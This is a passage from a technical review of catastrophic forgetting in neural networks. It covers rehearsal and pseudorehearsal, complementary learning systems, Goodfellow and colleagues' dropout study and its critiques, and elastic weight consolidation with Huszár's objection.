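His 1998 paper illustrates the method with measurements of iris flowers. Each flower is described by four numbers, such as petal length, which the network had to copy. It learned 30 flowers of one species together, then 20 of another species one at a time. Without rehearsal, the error on the original 30 rose sharply after the first new flower and kept rising. With rehearsal, Robins trained each new flower alongside five old ones, chosen at random again for each pass. This kept performance on the original flowers close to its initial level, although each pass included only a small fraction of them. He concluded that rehearsal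 should be "broad" but does not need to be "deep", meaning that it should cover many old items but need not fully retrain any of them.

In 1995, Robins had introduced a method for cases in which the old items are no longer available. He called it pseudorehearsal, and it works as follows:

1. Train the network on the original items, which can then be thrown away.
2. Generate a random input, pass it through the network and record the output. The pair forms a pseudoitem, whose target is whatever the network currently produces.
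3. Repeat this to build a collection of pseudoitems. Robins used 128 for the irises.
4. Train the network on one new item together with a few pseudoitems, five in this case, drawing a different few on each pass.
5. Stop when the network has learned the new item, then build a fresh collection of pseudoitems before introducing the next.

After the network was trained on all 20 new flowers, its error on the original species was about 2% of the error without rehearsal and was rising only gradually. Random inputs look nothing like flowers, but the network's outputs for them still contain information about its weights. Training the network to keep giving those outputs discourages changes to the function it has learned, except near the new item. Researchers later adapted self-generated rehearsal to language models.

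Rehearsing pseudoitems works less well than rehearsing real items, because pseudoitems preserve everything the network currently does, including what it does by accident. For example, the three-weight unit from the start of the report has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) after learning A. If it rehearses A itself while learning B, it can move to (1, 0, −1), which is correct for both. But if it rehearses three pseudoitems with independent inputs, only the old weights fit them, and those weights give 0.5 for B instead of −1, so the unit cannot fit the pseudoitems and also learn B. A network with hidden units has more freedom to change its outputs for some inputs while preserving them for others, but French still warned in 1997 that training might fail to converge with too many pseudoitems, which he called pseudopatterns.

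The method also depends on how well the network generalized from its original items. Robins notes that a network that fitted them with a smooth function will generally produce useful pseudoitems, while one with an erratic fit may not. The iris experiment measured only how accurately the network copied old flowers, not whether it could tell them from flowers it had never seen, which was the other half of Ratcliff's problem. But pseudorehearsal also worked on other kinds of task, including classifying mushrooms.

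### A fast memory that teaches a slow one

McClelland and colleagues thought that researchers looking for a single network with less overlap had overlooked evidence about the brain. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby structures severely impairs memory for new events but can leave much older memories intact. The group explained this by the division of labour between hippocampus and neocortex described earlier, which they called complementary learning systems.

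In their account, an experience produces a pattern of activity spread across the neocortex. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of this pattern and stores it quickly, using a sparse code in which the patterns for even similar situations overlap little. Later, a reminder or sleep can reactivate the stored pattern, and connections back to the neocortex recreate the original activity there. Each time, the neocortical connections change slightly. After enough repetitions interleaved with other experience, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

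The best evidence for such a transfer comes from the timing of the damage. In two experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something performed at chance, but rats that lost it later did much better. Later damage would not have led to better performance if the brain had stored a short-lived copy and a separate lasting one from the start. In people with severe damage, memory loss can reach back 15 years or more. Recordings from rats also showed that hippocampal cells that were active together during exploration tended to be active together again in later sleep. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus then recreates the activity in the neocortex.

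French objected that a network receiving only new information can still lose the old, so slow transfer from the hippocampus would not by itself protect the neocortex. Interleaved training in the penguin simulation kept showing the network all the original facts, but people often do not encounter old information again. French, for example, vividly remembered his grandfather's kitchen table after 20 years without seeing it, although he had seen thousands of other tables since.

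He used pseudopatterns to supply the missing practice. His 1997 network has one area for new learning and another for long-term storage. When a new item arrives, the storage area generates pseudopatterns, and the learning area trains on these together with the item. Once it has learned them all, it copies its weights into the storage area. Unlike a standard network, which forgot catastrophically, this one forgot gradually. Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset independently developed a similar design. It was not known whether the brain does anything comparable, but Robins suggested that dreaming sleep might play this role.

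A hippocampus may not protect every kind of learning either. In experiments at the University of Liège, rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They adjusted to the second 40-second period no faster than they had to the change before it, which suggests that they had kept nothing from the first. Rats that had initially learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them. This may be catastrophic forgetting in an animal, or the first group may have learned to follow the latest schedule because they had never had a reason to remember two intervals.

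### What was settled by 1999

Ten years after McCloskey and Cohen's chapter, researchers agreed that catastrophic forgetting was real, that it did not depend on the details of the addition network, and that some networks with distributed representations could avoid it. Its severity depended on the training schedule, how similar the items were, and how much their representations overlapped. Mixing old items into new training reliably reduced it, and pseudoitems were often an adequate substitute when the originals were unavailable.

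No one had yet shown that a single distributed network could generalize well, distinguish old items from new and resist interference at the same time. It was also unclear whether every system that forgets gradually must keep its representations separate, or whether two separate networks were necessary. The evidence came mostly from very small networks. French's sharpening experiment used eight hidden units, and Robins's iris network had three or four.

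## Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison of training methods and task pairs

Researchers paid little attention to catastrophic forgetting in the first years of the deep learning revival, which began around 2006. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) returned to the problem by comparing eight ways of training a network on three pairs of tasks. They also wanted to check a claim from the same year that networks forget far less when their hidden units compete. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, gave the best results on every pair, while the best type of hidden unit varied between pairs.

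### Units that compete

In *Compete to Compute*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2013) used a method they called local winner-take-all, which divides each hidden layer into blocks of two units. In each block, the unit with the higher activation passes that activation on, and the other outputs zero. Each example then changes only the weights of the winning units, so they expected units that specialize in one set of data to stay mostly unchanged while the network learns another.

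Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They trained each network on the digits 0 to 4 until its loss fell to a fixed level, then saved the weights of its output layer. Next, they gave the network a new output layer and trained it on the digits 5 to 9 until its loss reached the same level. Finally, they restored the saved output layer and tested the network on 0 to 4 again.

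| Hidden units | Error on 0–4 after learning 0–4 | Error on 0–4 after learning 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Local winner-take-all | 1.55% | 6.12% |
| Rectified linear | 1.30% | 16.63% |
| Sigmoid | 1.38% | 57.84% |

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Compete to Compute* suggested another explanation, that networks with competing units may forget less because they learn the new digits faster and so reach the required loss after less training. In their reply, Srivastava and colleagues promised further experiments but did not answer this point.

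Goodfellow and colleagues thought the test was too narrow. It used one training algorithm, one pair of tasks, one stopping point and one set of hyperparameters, which are settings such as layer size and learning rate that the experimenter chooses before training.

### Eight methods, 25 networks each

Goodfellow and colleagues combined two training algorithms with four types of hidden unit. The first algorithm was ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The second was dropout, which randomly sets some inputs and hidden activations to zero each time the network processes an example, with a probability of about 0.2 for each input and 0.5 for each hidden unit. Each unit must therefore be useful in many different combinations of other units, which usually helps the network generalize. After training, all units stay on, and their outgoing weights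 are scaled down to compensate.

The four types of unit differ in their activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input z into its output. Sigmoid units use the S-shaped curve familiar from the networks of the 1980s, and rectified linear units, or rectifiers, replace negative values with zero:

sigmoid: f(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

rectifier: f(z) = max(0, z)

The other two types work in groups. Local winner-take-all keeps the largest value in each group and sets the rest to zero, while maxout passes on only the largest value, as a single number. For a group of two units, the outputs are as follows:

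| Total inputs | Sigmoid | Rectifier | Local winner-take-all | Maxout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.88 and 0.73 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| 2 and −1 | 0.88 and 0.27 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| −1 and −2 | 0.27 and 0.12 | 0 and 0 | −1 and 0 | −1 |

For each pair of tasks, Goodfellow and colleagues trained 25 networks with each of the eight methods, or 200 networks in all. Each network had two hidden layers and randomly chosen hyperparameters. The random settings included the size of each layer, the starting weights, and the schedules for the learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next. They chose settings at random because researchers who tune networks by hand may do it better for the methods they know or prefer.

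Every network went through the same procedure:

1. Train on the old task until the error on its validation set, a set of examples kept out of training, has not improved for 100 passes.
2. Restore the weights that gave the lowest validation error.
3. Train on the new task alone until the error on the two validation sets combined has not improved for 100 passes.
4. After every pass in step 3, record the test error on both tasks.

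They then plotted all the pairs of errors from a method's 25 networks, with old-task error on the horizontal axis and new-task error on the vertical axis, and traced the lower left edge of the cloud of points. They called this edge a possibilities frontier. Suppose three networks have old-task and new-task errors of 2% and 6%, 4% and 3%, and 5% and 5%. The first two points are on the frontier because each has a lower error than the other on one task. The third is not on the frontier because the second has lower errors on both tasks.

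A frontier therefore shows the best compromises a method can reach, not how much a typical network forgets. Neighbouring points may come from different networks or from the same network at different times. Because the curve follows the lowest test errors among thousands of measurements, it is somewhat optimistic and does not show how many of the 25 networks did badly.

### Three pairs of tasks

Both tasks in the first pair used the MNIST digits. Goodfellow and colleagues put the pixels in a different random order for each task but used the same order for every image within a task, so the two tasks contained the same information in different formats. They compared this to learning Italian after Spanish, where the grammar is similar but the words are different. A network might likewise keep its knowledge of how pen strokes form digits and learn only which pixels now make up a stroke.

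The networks learned both tasks, but apparently without rearranging the first layer's weights to match the new pixel order. In the best network, those weights looked much the same before and after training on the new order, which suggests that the higher layers adapted instead. This makes sense, because rearranging the first layer's weights would have stopped them from working for the old order.

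For a pair of similar tasks, Goodfellow and colleagues had the network classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with a different product category for each task. For a dissimilar pair, they used reviews for one task and images of two classes of digit for the other. They compressed the 5,000 numbers describing each review to 784, the number of pixels in a digit image, so that one network could take both as input.

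On all three pairs, dropout improved the combined validation performance of every type of unit. It also gave the lowest error on the old task, the lowest error on the new task, and the best compromises between them.

The ranking of the units was much less consistent. Sigmoid units were the worst in some conditions and the best in others. With plain gradient descent, local winner-take-all was worse than everything except sigmoid units along most of the frontier for the shuffled digits, and it was the worst of all eight methods on the two review tasks. But on the dissimilar pair, it had the lowest error on the new task. Only maxout with dropout appeared somewhere on the overall frontier for all three pairs, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommended it to anyone who lacked the resources to test several types.

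Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that competing units resist forgetting in general. Their results support this conclusion, but they did not repeat the experiment with the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, so competing units may still have had an advantage there. That experiment also used a separate output layer for each group of digits, which makes remembering easier.

### Did dropout work by allowing larger networks?

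Before dropout, researchers often kept a network small to stop it from overfitting (learning accidental details of its training examples). Dropout reduces overfitting in another way, so the best networks trained with it can be larger. In a preliminary search on MNIST, the best rectifier network with dropout had 56% more weights than the best one without it. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks without dropout forget more because they have barely enough capacity for the first task.

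For the shuffled digits and the two review tasks, dropout usually increased the size of the best network and never reduced it for any type of unit, which fits this explanation fairly well. On the dissimilar pair, though, dropout reduced the best size for most types of unit and still improved performance. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that larger networks could be only part of the reason and that dropout must also help in some way they could not explain.

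Even the favourable results are weak evidence for the capacity explanation. The best size in each condition comes from the most successful of only 25 random networks, so it could depend heavily on chance. And if the best networks with dropout are larger, that does not show that their size protects the old task. Comparing networks of the same size with and without dropout would be a more direct test.

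Extra capacity can reduce forgetting. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) examines a linear model that learns two tasks related by a random rotation, a simplified counterpart of shuffling the pixels. The model forgets less when it has many more weights than it needs to fit the examples. But extra hidden units made little difference on the addition facts, where similar problems activated nearly the same inputs. Adding units may help more when the tasks' inputs have little in common.

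### Must a convex learner forget everything?

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that some simpler learning systems must forget the old task completely. Their example was the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two classes. Such systems have a convex loss, which means that between any two settings of the weights, the graph of the loss never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. A convex loss has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, so they argued that training on the second task always ends at the same weights, wherever it starts. Anything the system still gets right on the first task is then due to chance similarities between the tasks.

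The argument holds if the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it. But a convex loss can also have a flat-bottomed trough, with many equally good solutions. The three-weight linear unit described earlier has a loss of this kind. Any weights whose last two sum to −1 solve pattern B, so where training on B ends depends on where it starts:

| Weights before training on B | Weights after training on B | Output for A (target 1) |
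|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), nothing learned | (0, −0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0), A learned | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 |

The unit that first learned A remains closer to the right answer, so it has not forgotten A completely. Evron and colleagues study such a model, in which the loss on each task is convex. They prove that when it cycles through T jointly solvable tasks in d dimensions for k iterations, its forgetting is at most T² times the smaller of 1/√k and d/k.

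Adding a penalty on large weights, as support vector machines do, removes the trough. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, the unit has only one best solution for B, (0, −0.476, −0.476), and will eventually reach it from any starting point. With a learning rate of 0.1, it has almost finished learning B after 20 steps, when its output for B is −0.94. But about 82% of the trace of A is still present then, and the output for A is 0.14. The output for A falls to −0.48 only if training continues for hundreds of steps. So even when the argument holds, how much the unit forgets depends on when training stops.

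### Using old data to decide when to stop

Goodfellow and colleagues' networks did not train on old examples while learning the new task, but the old task's validation set helped determine when training ended. This matters more for the comparisons of each network's best combined score than for the frontiers, which include every pass up to the end.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that a stopping rule of this kind can have a large effect. They trained networks on ten tasks in a row, with up to 100 passes per task, but stopped when the error on earlier tasks had risen for five passes. Most tasks received only two effective passes. Because the rule stopped training when the networks were forgetting, it hid some of the forgetting the experiment was meant to measure. They therefore ran another test with exactly ten passes per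 task.

Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, objected to such stopping rules and to choosing hyperparameters after seeing the results on all the tasks. A robot that has to learn new objects may have no room to store old images, and its designers do not know what it will encounter later. Pfülb and Gepperth therefore chose each network's size and initial learning rate using only the first task. They then trained the network on the second task for a fixed ten passes and measured its accuracy on all the classes together.

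Under these conditions, dropout hardly helped. When networks learned five MNIST digits and then the other five, they ended with 47% accuracy on all ten with dropout and 48% without it. A network that recognizes only the five new digits can score about 50%. When networks learned nine digits and then one more, they ended at 10% with or without dropout, the score a network would get by labeling every image as the new digit. The same kinds of network reached about 98% when trained on all ten digits together. Pfülb and Gepperth found catastrophic forgetting with dropout on all nine image datasets they tested when the second task introduced new classes, and competing units did no better.

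These results are consistent with the original finding that dropout offers better compromises. A frontier includes points early in training on the new task, when the network has learned some of that task and still remembers most of the old one. Someone without data from the old task cannot tell when the network has reached such a point.

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged another limitation, the small size of the datasets. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies conditions under which ordinary gradient descent forgets arbitrarily little. In several of its experiments, forgetting of earlier tasks fell sharply or vanished when later tasks had more data. Results from a few thousand reviews may therefore not hold for larger collections.

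### Dropout over longer sequences

Goodfellow and colleagues used only two tasks at a time. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, trained networks on five tasks, using either a new pixel order for each task or digits rotated a further 10 degrees each time. All the networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, so differences in size could not explain the results.

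| Accuracy after all five tasks | Plain gradient descent | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels, first task | 60.6% | 88.2% |
| Shuffled pixels, fifth task | 92.4% | 89.9% |
| Rotated digits, first task | 65.9% | 81.1% |
| Rotated digits, fifth task | 94.1% | 92.8% |

The networks trained with dropout remembered the first task much better but learned the last one slightly less well. Over 20 tasks, their average accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 59.2% for plain gradient descent.

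Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that dropout creates gates in the network, so that different tasks use different units. They counted how often each unit in the first layer was active for each task. Nearly all the units were active for every task without dropout, but with dropout many were active for only some tasks, and the pattern of activity for the first task stayed much the same after the network had learned all five. French wanted a similar effect from activation sharpening, but with dropout no one had to specify how many units should be active.

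Their mathematical argument for the gates is less convincing. Dropout adds variance to a unit's input in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a unit stays on. They reason that this variance is small when p is near 0 or 1, so a stable network must have units that are almost always on or almost always off. But the main experiments fixed p at 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, and training could not change it. Training could still reduce the variance by making many units' outputs small, which would fit the activity counts.

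A more basic problem with the comparison is that Mirzadeh and colleagues reduced the learning rate by 20% after every task only in the networks with dropout. Their learning rate was 41% of the original by the fifth task and 1.4% by the twentieth. Smaller steps slow both forgetting and new learning, as in the table. The results therefore show that dropout combined with a falling learning rate works, but not how much of the benefit comes from dropout.

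In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, the same three researchers and Razvan Pascanu explained why the two changes might work well together. If the network has fully learned the old task, then approximately

forgetting ≤ ½ λ d²

where λ is the curvature of the old task's loss in its steepest direction and d is the distance that the weights move during new training. They argued that dropout lowers λ by leading the network to a broader minimum, while a falling learning rate lowers d. They tested a "stable" regime that combined dropout, small batches, and a high initial learning rate that fell after each task. On two tasks with shuffled pixels, forgetting on their measure was 19.4 without the stable regime. It was 12.5 when they used the regime only for the second task, 4.8 when they used it only for the first, and 1.6 when they used it for both. How the network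 learned the old task therefore mattered more than how carefully it learned the new one.

The stable regime also helped on a harder problem, in which a network learned 100 classes of colour photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection in 20 groups of five. Final average accuracy was 59.9% with the stable regime and 40.4% with ordinary training. But the stable regime changed several things at once, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout either.

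*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) supports the idea that the learning rate matters. It derives an upper limit on forgetting that depends on the squares of the learning rates and on the accumulated gradient alignment between old and new tasks. Cutting the rate to 41% would reduce a squared term to 17% of its original size. In an experiment with three pixel orders, Loke and colleagues found that networks using only dropout with plain gradient descent still forgot a significant amount of the first task while learning the third.

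### Are shuffled pixels a fair test?

Goodfellow and colleagues shuffled the pixels to test whether a network could reuse what it had learned when the input format changed. Later researchers called this task permuted MNIST and made it a standard test of methods for preventing forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation. Pfülb and Gepperth found that it was too easy. With two pixel orders, even an ordinary network without protection showed no catastrophic forgetting, although the same network failed completely when the second task introduced new digits.

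Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, proposed a reason. In the real world, new situations tend to look like old ones, so a network makes confident mistakes. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 may give a probability close to 1 that a 7 is a 2. Shuffled digits look nothing like its earlier training data, so its predictions are less confident. Confident mistakes produce larger gradients because, with the usual classification loss, the gradient at each output unit equals the predicted probability minus the correct one. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, training pushes that output down with a gradient of 0.99, compared with only 0.1 for a probability of 0.1.

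Goodfellow and colleagues measured the networks' uncertainty early in training on the second task using entropy, which is zero when a network is certain and rises as it spreads its predictions over more classes. The average entropy was 0.453 for shuffled digits and 0.003 for new digits. The gradients in the final layer were also much smaller for the shuffled digits, as they had predicted. But the shuffled task used the same ten labels as before, while the new-digit task introduced five labels that the network had learned never to give, so some of the confident mistakes must have come from the change of labels.

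Permuted MNIST becomes harder with more tasks, as the drop to 60.6% after five pixel orders showed, but it still may not be representative. Loke and colleagues found less forgetting with shuffled pixels than with digits rotated by 0, 40 and 90 degrees, but about the same amount as with rotations of 0, 10 and 20 degrees. This fits the result for linear models that forgetting is worst when tasks are somewhat related but not nearly identical.

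Farquhar and Gal also showed how much the output layer matters. Several methods seemed to solve learning MNIST two digits at a time when the network was told which two digits to choose between, but when it had to choose among all ten, methods that relied only on protecting old weights forgot every pair except the latest. Srivastava and colleagues had given their networks similar help by restoring the old output layer before the test. This may be one reason why their competing units forgot much less than those in Pfülb and Gepperth's experiments, which shared one output layer.

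*Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) reports that methods with separate outputs for each task have exceeded 99% accuracy on the standard MNIST tests. It proposes harder versions of these tests that limit how much old data a method may store.

### When measures of forgetting disagree

All of these comparisons measured retention, or performance on the old task after new training. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) asked whether other measures would lead to the same conclusions. They compared four optimizers, the rules for turning gradients into steps: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. RMSProp adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines RMSProp with momentum.

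A small network learned to tell the digits 1 and 2 apart, then 3 and 4, then went through both pairs again. It moved on as soon as its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. Besides retention, Ashley and colleagues measured savings, which they called relearning. They also measured activation overlap, an updated version of French's measure, and pairwise interference, which is the change in error on one example after a training step on another. The ranks, with 1 for the least forgetting, were as follows:

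| Measure | Plain | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 2 | 3= | 1 | 3= |
| Relearning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |
| Pairwise interference | 1 | 3= | 2 | 3= |

Adam did badly on all four, but the best optimizer depended on the measure. A single score can also mislead, as the relearning results show. Plain gradient descent needed an average of 106 steps to learn the first pair and 52 to relearn it, while RMSProp needed 60 and then 49. RMSProp relearned the digits slightly sooner but ranked lower because it had learned them so quickly the first time that it had less room to improve.

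On a similar task with pictures of clothing, retention was useless for comparing the four optimizers, because all of them left the network with less than 0.1% accuracy on the first pair. Relearning times still differed, but every optimizer took longer to relearn the pair than to learn it originally. With plain gradient descent, the average rose from 58 steps to 76. Hetherington and Seidenberg had found savings after severe forgetting, but here the trained network learned the pair more slowly than a new one, probably because it first had to unlearn its confident wrong answers.

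The results for RMSProp also bear on the explanation of dropout as a set of gates. RMSProp retained the most but had more activation overlap than plain gradient descent, so retention must depend on more than keeping the active units separate. Ashley and colleagues recommended measuring at least retention and relearning, but Goodfellow and colleagues' frontiers do not show whether dropout would also have done better on relearning. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) raises a related objection to accuracy as a measure, because a low score can mean either that the network has lost what it learned or that it still has it but cannot use it.

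The rankings changed again when Ashley and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning. In one test, a network learned to estimate the value of each state in Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Plain gradient descent now had the worst pairwise interference of the four optimizers, while Adam tied for the best. Goodfellow and colleagues had used digits and reviews to explore how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no one had yet quantified that relationship for agents that learn from rewards.

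## Elastic weight consolidation: protecting the weights an old task used

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known method for reducing forgetting without keeping old data. It keeps each weight near its value after training on the old task, with a stronger constraint on weights that matter more to that task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Loke and colleagues published a replication under the same title in 2025.

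The group reasoned that a large network can solve the old task with many settings of its weights, so a solution to the new task probably lies close to the one it has already found for the old task. They took the idea of protecting individual weights from research on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months while it learns other things, and erasing the enlarged parts erases the skill. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* explains the word "elastic" with a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

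### The old solution as a prior

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the method from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights θ instead of a single setting. Data from task A turn its initial distribution, the prior, into an updated one, the posterior, which then serves as the prior for task B:

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

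The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B. The second contains everything learned from A, so if we had this term exactly, we could discard A's data without causing any forgetting.

For a real network, this distribution is far too complicated to compute. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore used the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a bell-shaped distribution centred on θ*, the weights at the end of training on A. At that point −log p(θ | A) is at a minimum, so its slope is zero and its curvature determines how fast it rises nearby:

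−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij (θ_i − θ*_i)(θ_j − θ*_j) + constant

The table of curvatures H has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes a million million entries for a network with a million weights. EWC estimates H with a quantity called the Fisher information, F, and keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry F_i per weight. While learning B, the network then minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

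Here λ is a number that the experimenter chooses to set how much the old task counts against the new one.

### What the Fisher information measures

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, sets out the exact calculation. For each old input, take each possible label and work out how steeply its log probability changes with weight i. Square that slope, average over the labels using the network's own predicted probabilities, and then average over the old inputs. The result is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the network's predictions on the old task.

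The three-weight linear unit outputs a number and not a probability, so we treat its output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, which corresponds to using squared error. The slope of the log-probability with respect to weight i is then the random deviation from the mean times the input x_i, and its average square is x_i². For pattern A, with input (1, 1, 0), this gives F = (1, 1, 0).

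After learning A, the unit has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). The penalty ties down the first two weights and leaves the third free, so training on B ends with only the third weight changed, at −1.5. A penalty that treats all the weights equally does much worse:

| Training on B | Final weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | −1 |
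| Equal penalty on all weights, λ = 1 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| EWC, any λ above 0 | (0.5, 0.5, −1.5) | 1 | −1 |

The unit does forget some of A while learning B. Training lowers the second weight at first, and the penalty pulls it back as the third weight takes over. With small steps, the second weight falls to about 0.09 before recovering when λ = 1, but only to about 0.39 when λ = 10. If training stops early, a network may therefore keep less of the old task than the formula implies.

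### What the diagonal leaves out

The full Fisher information for pattern A also has an entry of 1 for the first two weights as a pair, because A depends only on their sum. One weight can therefore rise without harm if the other falls by the same amount. The diagonal leaves out this entry, so it shows only that each weight matters.

This didn't affect pattern B, because the third weight was free. But suppose the new pattern is (0, 1, 0) with target 0. The weights (1, 0, 0) solve both patterns, and training with the full Fisher information would reach them. With only the diagonal and λ = 1, the weights settle at (0.5, 0.25, 0), and both outputs are wrong: 0.75 for A and 0.25 for the new pattern.

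Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, prove that two layers with the same average diagonal can differ in steepest curvature by a factor as large as the number of weights in a layer. EWC would protect both equally, although changes to one could cause far more forgetting. They measured a steepest curvature of 3,167 in an early group of layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and 23.5 in its output layer. They recommend protecting early layers more strongly, which improved EWC in their tests. Another group kept approximate off-diagonal entries within each layer, and their network was still over 90% accurate after 50 tasks with shuffled pixels.

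### Shuffled digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, the shuffled-pixel task from Goodfellow and colleagues' study. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 rectifiers on three pixel orders in turn, making 20 passes through the data for each. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot more of the first order as training continued. An equal penalty on all the weights reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second order properly, as it had with the three-weight unit. With EWC, the network learned each new order and kept its accuracy on the earlier ones.

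They then compared EWC with dropout over longer sequences, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each number of tasks. The dropout networks also used the stopping rule that Loke and colleagues later criticized. As tasks accumulated, average accuracy fell steadily with dropout but only modestly with EWC. In their replication, Loke and colleagues also found that networks trained with EWC forgot much less than those with plain training, though they learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

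Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether EWC gives each task its own part of the network by comparing the Fisher information for pairs of tasks in a network with six hidden layers. When the tasks differed only in the shuffling of an 8-by-8 square of pixels, they depended on similar weights throughout the network. When the shuffled square was 26 by 26, they depended on different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, where both tasks used the same ten labels.

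These results are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2017, since Pfülb and Gepperth later found permuted MNIST too easy a test.

### Ten Atari games

The harder test used a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns the value of each action from the screen and the score. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose ten games at random from 19 that a DQN can learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. The agent played one game for a long stretch, then another, and returned to each several times. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of games and four random seeds for each set.

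Each game added between 0 (random play) and 1 (human level or better) to the total score, so the maximum was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent forgot how to play each game soon after it stopped playing it. With EWC, the agent learned several games and remembered how to play them.

The EWC agent still scored lower than ten separately trained DQNs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues plotted the difference but gave no figure, though the separate networks should score close to 10, given how the games were chosen. The agent also relied on more than the EWC penalty. Its network had about four times as many weights as the standard DQN, and a few of its parameters were specific to each game. It stored recent experience separately for each game and replayed it while learning that game, so the experiment did keep some data. A separate model inferred which game was on the screen, and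 giving the agent the correct answer instead improved the score only modestly.

Part of the shortfall may come from the Fisher estimate. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on the game Breakout and added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly avoided the weights with high Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimate picks out important weights. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimate, did as much damage as noise that favoured unimportant weights. EWC therefore leaves some weights that the old game needs free to change.

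### Huszár's objection

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept the penalty centred on the weights after task A and added a second one centred on the weights after task B. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts A twice. The network learned B under a penalty for moving away from the weights it had learned for A, so the weights after B already reflect both tasks.

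For example, suppose a single weight θ has to serve three tasks, A, B and C, with losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)². The best compromise is 1. Training on A gives 0, and training on B with λ = 1 then gives 0.5. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 lead to 0.83 after C, which is too close to A's optimum of 0. Huszár's version uses a single penalty centred on the latest value, 0.5, with the strengths for A and B added together, and leads to exactly 1. It also needs a fixed amount of memory, whereas separate penalties need more for every task.

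Huszár added that a larger λ for later tasks could offset the bias, so researchers who tune λ automatically might never notice it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 that their penalty was empirically valid. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) reported a direct comparison in which three of the same researchers took part. The single penalty in this comparison also let the protection of older tasks fade slightly with each new task.

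The networks learned to read 50 handwritten alphabets in sequence:

| Method | Average accuracy after one round | After five rounds | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC, separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| EWC, single penalty | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| Separate network for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

The difference between the two versions after one round is smaller than the variation between orders of the alphabets. In a small network that learned five pixel orders with 500 or 1,000 steps on each, separate penalties retained more. Huszár assumes that training reaches the minimum each time, so that the latest weights fully reflect the earlier tasks, but short training stops before that point. His correction is right in theory and saves a lot of memory, but it does not always reduce forgetting.

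### Running out of free weights

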